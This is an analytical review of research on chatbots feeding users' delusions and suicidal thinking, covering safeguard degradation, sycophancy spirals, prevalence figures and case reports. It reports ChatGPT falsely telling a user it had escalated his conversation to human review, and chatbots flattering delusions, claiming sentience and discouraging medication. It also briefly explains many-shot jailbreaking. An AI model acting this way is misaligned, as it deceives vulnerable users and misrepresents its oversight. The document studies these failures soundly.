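A conversation continues e^β₁ times as long after a message with the code as after one without it, so a β₁ of 0.69 would mean twice as long. This ratio was more than 2 for romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, and more than 1.5 for the chatbot's claims of sentience.

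The regression can't show that a declaration of love keeps people talking. At the halfway point, 500 messages remain in a conversation of 1,000, and 10 remain in a conversation of 20. For a given fraction completed, the remaining length depends only on the total length, so β₁ mainly measures whether a code is more common in long conversations. Romance might prolong them, or it might appear only after people have been talking for a long time. Moore and colleagues allow for both directions in their abstract, but in their conclusion they write that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations.

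A better test would be to compare each user's conversations that reached message 100 and check whether those with a romantic message by then went on longer than the others. This would show which came first, but loneliness on a particular night could still cause both the romance and the long conversation. Ruling that out would require an experiment. A developer could give a random half of consenting users a version of the chatbot trained not to profess love or sentience, then compare how long the two groups talked. Nobody would face a greater risk than before, because the experiment would only remove a behavior the chatbot already has.

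### Adler's analysis of the Brooks transcript

In October 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, published an analysis of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. The classifiers he used all came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which had developed them to study users' emotional wellbeing and released them in March 2025, two months before the conversation began.

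According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, Adler applied some of them to a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. Press accounts such as Futurism's present these as shares of all ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but the sample was only about 2% of the conversation. If Adler chose the messages at random, the sampling error is several percentage points. If he chose them from a stretch when the delusion was at its height, the figures apply only to that stretch.

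These shares can't be compared with Moore and colleagues' 65% for praise and encouragement, because the definitions and classifiers differ. They also need the same correction for error and the same comparison with ordinary conversations. A classifier that finds unwavering agreement in 80% of harmless chats would be a poor way to detect harmful ones, even if it gave this conversation a high score.

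Adler says in Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His results support the claim about detection, at least for the sample. The claim about the disconnected signal is harder to establish from outside, because OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its products and a transcript doesn't record what the company's internal systems detected.

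Adler's other main finding, from reading the conversation, was that ChatGPT falsely claimed to be reporting it to OpenAI. After Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusion, it told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", that it had submitted several critical flags, and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler wondered whether it had gained the ability to do this since he left OpenAI, so he asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

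A false promise of this kind can do harm because a user who thinks a person at the company is already reviewing the conversation has less reason to look for help elsewhere. It is also hard to detect automatically. A classifier for agreement isn't designed to detect it, and one for misrepresented abilities needs accurate information about what the product can do. That may be one reason Gemini and the human raters so often disagreed about this code.

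Brooks himself contacted OpenAI more than once. Adler found that the support team's replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalization settings. He recommends that companies staff their support teams properly, use the safety tools they have built, and nudge users in long sessions to start new ones. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

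## Why the behavior grows as a conversation gets longer

Adler's advice to steer users into new sessions makes sense only if a chatbot's behavior gets worse as a session grows. OpenAI had conceded this on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, writing that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that as a conversation grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. A spokesperson repeated the admission the next day in nearly the same words, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025).

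OpenAI did not say how much less reliable the safeguards become, or after how many turns. It said only that it had "learned over time" about the problem, without saying when. Its example, of "many messages over a long period of time", could describe one session or many.

The hotline example doesn't show that anything degraded either, because a safeguard that is equally reliable at every turn will also fail in a long enough conversation.

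### More chances to fail, or a higher chance each time

Suppose that each reply has the same probability p of breaking the rules, whatever happened before it. The chance of at least one bad reply in n turns is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing on each turn, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% after 10 turns, 63% after 1,000, and over 99% after 5,000, roughly the length of Allan Brooks's conversation. The risk accumulates because each turn gives the model another chance to fail, even though the chance per turn stays the same.

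Degradation means that p, the probability of a bad reply on a given turn, rises with the turn number. If p climbs steadily from 0.1% at the first turn to 1% at the thousandth, the user should expect five or six bad replies, rather than the one expected if p stayed at 0.1%. About 70% of the bad replies will come in the second half of the conversation, compared with 50% under accumulation alone.

The two problems need different remedies. Breaking a conversation of 1,000 turns into a hundred sessions of ten helps with degradation, provided that each session starts afresh, but it doesn't reduce accumulation, because the user still receives 1,000 replies. To reduce accumulated failures, a developer has to lower p everywhere or add a second safeguard behind the first.

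Long conversations may contain more bad replies simply because they contain more replies, or because the model becomes more likely to fail as a conversation goes on. Counting how many long conversations contain a bad reply can't separate these explanations. Researchers need the share of bad replies at each turn number, and even those shares can mislead. A user at turn 800 may be sending more alarming messages than at turn 8, and people whose chatbot indulges them may be more likely to reach turn 800. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving a model the same message after no earlier turns, after 50 and after 500, many times each, and comparing the failure rates. If the rates are equal, long conversations contain more bad replies only because they contain more replies.

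This test needs many replies because the failures are rare. Reliably telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes more than 20,000 replies at each conversation length, which is a lot for a university team but very little for a company whose product has hundreds of millions of users.

The formula's assumption that replies are independent is also doubtful. A chatbot that endorsed a theory at turn 40 will probably endorse it at turn 41, so bad replies cluster. For the same average rate of bad replies, fewer conversations contain any than the formula implies, but those that do contain more of them.

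### The same message after a longer history

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came close to the clean test with real conversations. The team took stretches of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people who had reported harm, and had other models write a new reply to each of the user's messages. The team left the original chatbot's replies in the conversation and never added the new ones. For one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they then added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch and scored the replies again.

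When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies with no added messages and in 41.1% with 350 added messages. Both figures are rates per reply, so the greater number of replies in a longer conversation can't explain the increase. But nearly three-quarters of the failures with 350 added messages would have happened even if the rate had stayed at 30.0%.

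The size of the increase is uncertain. For the 350-message rate, Moore and colleagues left out stretches with fewer than 350 messages before them, so the two rates come from partly different conversations. The self-harm measure also uses only 40 stretches from six people.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, used an invented user instead, which let them give every model the same conversation history. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team then sent five models the same 12 messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. In one message, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he considers hiding his beliefs from a clinician.

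People scored the replies from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behavior. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. When asked at the start whether it was conscious, it said no, but after 116 turns it described itself as "an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history, scoring 1.65.

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, improved as the history grew. They did more to question Lee's beliefs and point him to help, and they often drew on the established relationship to do it, for example by taking responsibility for earlier replies that had misled him. The raters knew how much history each reply had, though not which model had written it. Knowing this might have led them to exaggerate GPT-4o's decline, but it can't easily explain why the other two models improved. Whether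 replies get worse in long conversations therefore depends on the model.

Neither study fully separates a conversation's length from its content. At turn 116, Lee is more deluded than at turn 50, and the chatbot has acquired a name, Anima, and claims to be conscious. Sending the same 12 messages after 116 turns about home repairs would show whether length does anything by itself. Moore and colleagues approached the question statistically, with a regression that takes account of how the chatbot had behaved earlier:

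chance of the behavior = α + β₁ × (added messages / 100) + β₂ × (earlier share / 10 points) + error

The regression held constant the percentage of the chatbot's previous messages that showed the same behavior. Each additional 100 messages then raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and of replies expressing attachment or romance by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The effects on sycophancy and on facilitating harm were indistinguishable from zero. So length seems to matter beyond the repetition of bad replies. But the regression doesn't account for what the user had written or what character the chatbot was playing, and either could explain the remaining effect.

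### Training on short exchanges

One proposed cause is that models learn their safeguards mostly from short conversations. A model trained to respond safely to a single message about suicide may not do so at turn 400, when the user expresses the same thought in terms of a private belief system. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, report the criticism that safety training and testing often use isolated messages.

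In a longer test, the researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a simulated user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep and who gradually becomes psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated the situation as a clinical problem on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22, while four models never did. Because the messages become more alarming, the test can't show that any model's safeguards weakened, and several models did better toward the end, when the signs were plainer. GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the problem on day 7 but never suggested during the 30 days that the user take a break from the chatbot, a failure that a single-message test would have missed.

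Models also do worse in conversation on tasks unrelated to safety. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split coding, mathematics and other problems into pieces. The pieces of one problem included that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes, and that he wants 60. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance averaged 90% when the model received the whole problem at once and 65% when a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, but a fall from 90% to 65% is a drop of 28%, so the two figures must average the results differently.

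The models' best attempts were only slightly worse in conversation, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. Laban and colleagues trace this to models answering too early and then relying on their own answers. With the snowballs, a model might answer three hours before the user mentions the melting, then adjust that answer instead of working out the right one, five hours. This resembles a chatbot praising a theory before the user has given the details.

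*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. The 17 models tested did worse when the possible answers arrived over several turns. Models that at first declined to choose an answer went on to accept wrong suggestions about as readily as right ones.

These studies suggest that good single-turn results don't carry over to multi-turn conversations. They are weaker evidence about very long ones, because Laban and colleagues saw the drop in conversations of only two turns, while the problem OpenAI described sets in much later. The drop also isn't universal. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

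None of these researchers varied the training, so none tested the proposed cause directly. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model, one with long conversations among its safety examples and one without, and comparing their behavior at turn 400.

### Instructions that lose their influence

Developers usually place hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the model's next word, and in a long conversation that attention is spread over far more text. In 2024 Li and colleagues found that personas set in the opening instructions faded as conversations continued. LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Li and colleagues attributed the drift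 to "attention decay", meaning that the model's attention to the instructions weakened over time.

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the character its developer gave it. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured it in 23 models from 10 organizations during long coding sessions. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner. This is consistent with the original instruction having faded, although a reminder might also help a model that had drifted for some other reason.

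Fading instructions can't explain GPT-4o's decline in the conversation with Lee, because Nicholls and colleagues gave the models no hidden instructions. The transcript was about 30,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and GPT-4o's context window holds 128,000, so no early messages had dropped out. Safety training couldn't have dropped out either, because it is part of the model, not text in the conversation.

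Earlier messages are more likely to be lost in the longest conversations. Brooks's exchanges with ChatGPT are roughly ten times as long as the model's context window, so by the third week the window could not have still contained the first week's messages.

### Keeping up a tone and a role

A language model picks up patterns from the text in its context window without further training. After 200 replies in which a character called Lawrence marvels at a theory, another reply of the same kind is a very likely continuation. Attackers exploit this through many-shot jailbreaking. They fill the context window with examples of forbidden behavior, and the model becomes predictably more likely to imitate them as the number of examples grows. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that a deluded user may set off the same process unintentionally, in which case the chatbot writes most of the examples.

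In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift inside three models whose internal workings researchers can examine. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a prophet, and recorded its activations, the numbers its network computes as it writes. They then calculated the direction from the average character's activations to those of the model's ordinary role as a helpful assistant. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual role.

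In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious. Both kinds of conversation are common in chat logs involving delusions.

The team could also intervene. At selected layers of the network, they adjusted the activations with this rule:

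h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction of the axis and τ is a minimum. If the state falls below τ along v, the rule raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. In one conversation, a simulated user came to believe that the model Qwen 3 32B was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the team replayed the same user messages with the rule in place, Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team changed the suspected cause and saw the result change. But they showed this in only a few such conversations, with models less capable than those in leading products.

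Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that the change is less gradual than the word "drift" implies. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. They conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. If that is right, chatbots drift largely because users' messages do, and an ordinary request, such as one for a packing list, should bring the model most of the way back to its usual assistant behavior.

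Real logs suggest more persistence. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analyzed nearly all of the messages in the earlier chat-log study. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence then decays. They estimated its strength and its half-life, the number of later messages from the influenced party after which half of it is gone:

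| Influence | Strength (log-odds) | Half-life (messages) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is strong at first but almost gone after two replies. The chatbot's influence on itself lasts longer, and each new delusional reply adds to the remaining effect of earlier ones. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences and roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot message would be delusional.

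These estimates describe which messages tend to follow which but don't prove that one caused the other. If a user and a chatbot spend an evening on a theory of time travel, many consecutive replies will be delusional because of the subject, and the model may count that as the chatbot's influence on itself. The labels could add to the effect, because the program that assigned them saw the three preceding messages, and a delusional one might have made it more likely to label the next as delusional.

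A model's tendency to continue as it began can also help the user. In a simulated conversation in *The Psychogenic Machine*, a model offered crisis contacts, kept offering them as the user's delusion grew, and by turn 12 was telling the user to call emergency services immediately. The first few replies to a strange idea may therefore have a disproportionate effect on the rest of the conversation.

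### What memory carries over

A new session should remove the accumulated tone and role, unless the product's memory restores them. For example, a short saved note that the user calls the chatbot Lawrence and that the two are working on a mathematical discovery could bring back much of the earlier situation, even though the chat would look empty to the user.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Moore and colleagues did not test memory, and Nicholls and colleagues supplied the entire history as one conversation. The nearest evidence comes from coding, where *ContextEcho* reports that drift persisted across sessions and that condensing the earlier text did not reliably remove it. But a summary of a coding session is different from a saved note about a user's life, and the drift was in the model's manner and sense of identity, not in its response to a delusion.

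A comparison in *DelusionEval* does not establish whether memory contributes to the behavior. When GPT-4o replied again to messages from past conversations, 50.3% of its new replies contained delusional content, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues mention memory as one possible reason, since the original conversations might have used it and the replays did not. But they had picked these parts of the conversations because the original replies were bad, so new replies would look better on average even if memory had no effect.

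A developer could easily test memory properly by sending the same first message to new sessions with and without consenting users' saved notes, then comparing the replies.

### The loop between user and chatbot

The user changes during a conversation too. Suppose that someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and mentions it to a chatbot, which agrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can be written as:

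new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A user who thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true puts the odds at 1 to 9. If the user treats each agreeing reply as 1.5 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), ten such replies multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58. The odds become 6.4 to 1, and the user's confidence rises to about 86%. After 17 agreeing replies, it passes 99%.

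The only error in this arithmetic is the likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the chatbot would agree whether or not the user was right, its agreement provides no information, so the ratio should be 1 and the user's confidence should stay at 10%. In a milder case, the chatbot flatters the user 80% of the time and otherwise gives an honest opinion that is right 60% of the time. Each agreeing reply then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92/0.88, or about 1.05, and ten of them should raise the user's confidence only to about 15%.

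Chandra and colleagues built a fuller version of this process in February 2026. The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to their current belief in it.
2. The chatbot privately collects some facts that bear on the question, like the day's headlines.
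3. It reports one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic and picks whatever will most support the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot always does the latter.

In the simulations, the user started out 50% sure of each answer, and the chatbot had two facts per round, each pointing to the right answer 60% of the time. Each reported fact therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, as in the example above. The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

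In this model, users almost never became certain of something false when the chatbot was impartial. It happened significantly more often when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened to half of the users, and the other half became just as certain of the truth, for equally bad reasons. The chatbot agrees with whatever the user said last, which makes the user more likely to say it again, even though the chatbot isn't programmed to persuade anyone of anything.

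Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up random claims, to check that agreement, and not just false information, was misleading users. This chatbot misled some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic one at every level of π above zero, because its errors did not follow the user's opinion.

They then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that can choose which facts to report but can't invent any. This reduced the number of spirals without eliminating them. Each fact has a 40% chance of pointing to the wrong answer, so the chance that at least one of two facts does is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot therefore supports it 40% of the time, while a flattering but truthful one supports it 64% of the time, so the user sees evidence for the false belief more often than not. A chatbot that cites a real source for every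 statement can still mislead a user by leaving out other sources.

The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. An informed user tries to work out how often it is sycophantic while also trying to answer the original question. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery was so obvious that users disregarded what the chatbot said.

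Informed users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that stated only truths than to one that made things up, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of bias. Fact-checking a chatbot and warning its users are both worthwhile, but in this model the problem goes away only when the chatbot is no longer sycophantic.

### Whether real users behave this way

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar theory on 557 people. It starts from a proof that a rational person who is shown examples chosen to fit their current guess will grow more confident in it without, on average, getting closer to the truth. The participants played a game in which they had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

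Someone who guesses that a rule is "increases by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 learns nothing, though the numbers seem to confirm the guess. When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When it behaved normally, 5.9% did, compared with 8.4% when the researchers had told it to confirm people's guesses. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic versions.

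A version instructed to praise participants enthusiastically, but given no instructions about which numbers to show, did no worse than the ordinary one, at 11.8%. The choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm here than the praise did, so a developer who only reduced a chatbot's praise might leave the main problem in place.

So real people do make the mistake that the theory depends on, at least when the task is short and the answer doesn't matter to them. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

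The ideal user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation has weaknesses that many people lack. The naive version believes whatever the chatbot reports, and neither version ever asks anyone else. A stubborn person who pays little attention to chatbots reasons worse than the ideal user but is much safer. So the ideal user isn't quite the upper limit on real people's resistance that the team describes, and its spiral doesn't prove, as they argue, that ordinary people can spiral too. The simulation does show that a spiral doesn't require stupidity or illness, but it can't establish what share of real users are at risk, and its rates depend on numbers the team chose for plausibility.

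The paper roughly estimates π at 50% to 70% for real chatbots, citing the benchmark SycEval. This estimate calls for caution because SycEval's overall figure of 58.2% covers more than harmful agreement, for which the figure was only about 15%. The simulated effect appears even when π is 10%, so the argument still holds, but the more alarming results at higher values may not apply to real chatbots.

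The logs provide some evidence of the loop. Mehta and colleagues compared their model with a version in which the chatbot has no influence on the user, and the two-way version fitted the conversations far better. This is evidence about the order of messages, though, and an illness getting worse for other reasons could produce some of the same pattern.

Like the ideal user in the model, Brooks took the chatbot's agreement as evidence. But the informed user in the simulation soon notices when a chatbot agrees nearly all the time. Brooks's chatbot was just as agreeable, and he carried on even though he suspected flattery.

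The simulated chatbot also supports whatever the user said last, including doubts. When Brooks asked whether he was deluded, a chatbot like that would have told him that he might be. ChatGPT defended the theory instead. Perhaps he worded his questions in a way that invited reassurance. If he didn't, ChatGPT was agreeing with its own earlier replies more than with him, which is closer to the self-influence that Mehta and colleagues found than to sycophancy.

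The model also leaves out the second opinion from Gemini that ended Brooks's belief, because its user has only one source of information for all 100 rounds.

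## Judging how common the harm is and whether the chatbot caused it

Simulations can't show how many real people experience delusions or suicidal thinking while using a chatbot, and neither can the Human Line Project's count, which depends on who has heard of the group. OpenAI can estimate this better because it can search all its users' messages.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI published its figures on October 27, 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), as percentages of the users active in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, and the figure of 560,000 people in Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) is based on that total.

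| What the user's messages show | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows add up to almost 3 million people, but that total is too high because some users belong in more than one row. The two percentages for suicide also measure different things. The share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the share of users leaves out. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review for psychiatrists, repeats the 0.15% as the share of users who express suicidal ideation each week, but the actual share is probably higher.

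A weekly figure also doesn't give a yearly total. The number of people who showed signs of psychosis or mania over a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week.

Above all, these figures estimate distress, not harm done by ChatGPT. A man who has had schizophrenia for ten years and describes his voices to ChatGPT would count toward the 0.07% even if he got sensible advice. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a product with 800 million users would have many such conversations even if it never made anyone worse. But the 0.07% may leave out people like Allan Brooks, because it covers emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and OpenAI treats an isolated delusion as a less severe signal.

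### Why rare events are hard to count

Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 has signs of psychosis. A test has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of the people who have the signs, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of the people who don't. Among a million users:

- 100 have the signs, and the test flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 don't have the signs, and the test wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,999.
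- The test flags 10,098 people in all, and it is right about 99 of them, or 1%.

Anyone who treated the share of users flagged as the share with signs of psychosis would report 1%, a hundred times the true figure. The test would need a specificity of about 99.99% for even half of its flags to be right. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, explaining that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases.

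The company doesn't give its false-alarm rate or detection rate, or say whether it corrected the 0.07% for errors. If 0.07% is the share of users its system flagged, the false-alarm rate can't exceed that, so the system is far more specific than the test in the example. But small errors could still change the estimate. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 80%, the correction used earlier for coded messages gives a true share of 0.025%, or 200,000 people. With no false alarms and a detection rate of 50%, the true share is 0.14%, or about 1.1 million.

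Clinicians could measure the false alarms by reading a thousand flagged conversations. Missed cases are harder to find, because a random sample of 10,000 users would include only about seven people with the signs. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as it revises its definitions and methods, so a lower percentage next year wouldn't necessarily mean fewer people were ill.

### Four questions about one patient

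Even a perfect classifier couldn't tell which of these people would have been well without ChatGPT. That takes a judgment about each case, and four questions help:

- What came first, the symptoms or the heavy use of the chatbot?
- Did the symptoms get better and worse as use fell and rose?
- What else changed, such as sleep, drugs, medication or an earlier illness?
- What would probably have happened without the chatbot?

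*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose history is detailed enough to help judge whether the chatbot caused the harm. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, who had worked in software, had died three years before, and she asked the chatbot, among other things, whether he had made an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find".

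ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother. But as she kept pressing it through another sleepless night, it listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and said she wasn't crazy. Hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated and believed that she could communicate with him.

Ms. A had no known episodes of psychosis or mania before her conversations with ChatGPT. But she had already lost sleep when she opened the chat, and her own question included the idea that she was supposed to find her brother. The delusion may have been forming before ChatGPT encouraged it.

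**Whether symptoms tracked use**

Her delusions cleared up in hospital within a week and returned three months later, after she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Doctors look for this pattern when they suspect a drug is causing a side effect. It's weak evidence in her case because the hospital also gave her antipsychotics, which her psychiatrist stopped before the relapse. By then ChatGPT had also switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the new delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

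She was short of sleep before both episodes, the second time because of air travel. She had also restarted the stimulant before the relapse, and she said she had long been prone to magical thinking. Lost sleep is partly an alternative explanation for the episodes, but it is also one way the chatbot could have harmed her, since she spent the second sleepless night talking to it. Subtracting the effect of lost sleep would therefore understate ChatGPT's part.

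Without the chatbot, a grieving woman who had barely slept and was taking a stimulant might still have become psychotic that week, with a delusion about something else. Her second episode makes this more plausible. But she might also have given up on the question about her brother and gone to bed.

Pierre and colleagues conclude that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who wasn't involved in her care, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that ChatGPT was unlikely to be the sole cause. Both can be right. The chat log is good evidence that ChatGPT elaborated the first delusion and helped to sustain it, but not that she would have stayed well without it. According to his university, UCSF (2026), Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which is more accurate for a case like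 hers.

### Other patients, other answers

Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in six nights. He talked at length with GPT-4o, which told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his mania, and the order of events supports this view, because the transcript begins after he took the drugs.

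The chatbot's effect on his treatment is easier to trace. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. So a chatbot can harm a patient by delaying treatment even if it did not contribute to his illness. The chatbot also gave him some good advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. After he recovered, he gave the same prompt to another company's model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor.

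*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who thought online media were sending him coded messages. His doctors diagnosed psychosis and started medication. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only later, so the chatbot can't have started the illness, though it might have slowed his recovery.

In the case of a 13-year-old girl described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), the chats came first. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But when she reached hospital she also had cold symptoms, a mild fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which can point to a physical illness affecting the brain. The order of events is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot caused her condition.

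Doctors tend to publish striking cases, and a patient whose chatbot talked him out of a delusion may never see a psychiatrist. Case reports can therefore show that a harm is possible but not how common it is. Research has also produced more theory than data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counted seven articles on AI psychosis, six conceptual and one that tested chatbots on simulated users.

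### What hospital records show

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues looked for more cases in psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region. They searched notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 on 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them and judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Eleven of those cases mainly involved delusions, six involved suicidality or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

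Those 38 patients are 0.07% of the total. This isn't comparable to OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, also 0.07%, because the first figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years and the second is a share of ChatGPT users in a week. The Danish figure also doesn't measure how often chatbots cause harm. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search would have missed many users. The category "compatible with harm" also includes patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot. Mentions rose over the period, but so did the use of chatbots, and probably doctors' interest in them.

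The largest American study so far followed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. They kept those with a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted the resulting 73 patients into three groups:

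| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Ordinary use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. This fits the idea that a chatbot can influence a belief most while it is still forming. But doctors may also ask more questions when they first see someone with psychosis, and so learn more about chatbot use.

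The team then sorted the 28 cases of worsening by the chatbot's role, using the distinctions Torous and his co-authors had drawn. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, was the object of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in three. One case fitted no category. The team made these judgments from doctors' notes, without the chat logs and with an unvalidated rating system. The results still suggest that chatbots worsen existing symptoms much more often than they set off new ones, at least among people who reach a hospital. Even first psychotic episodes rarely occurred in people with no psychiatric history, since 25 of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication before.

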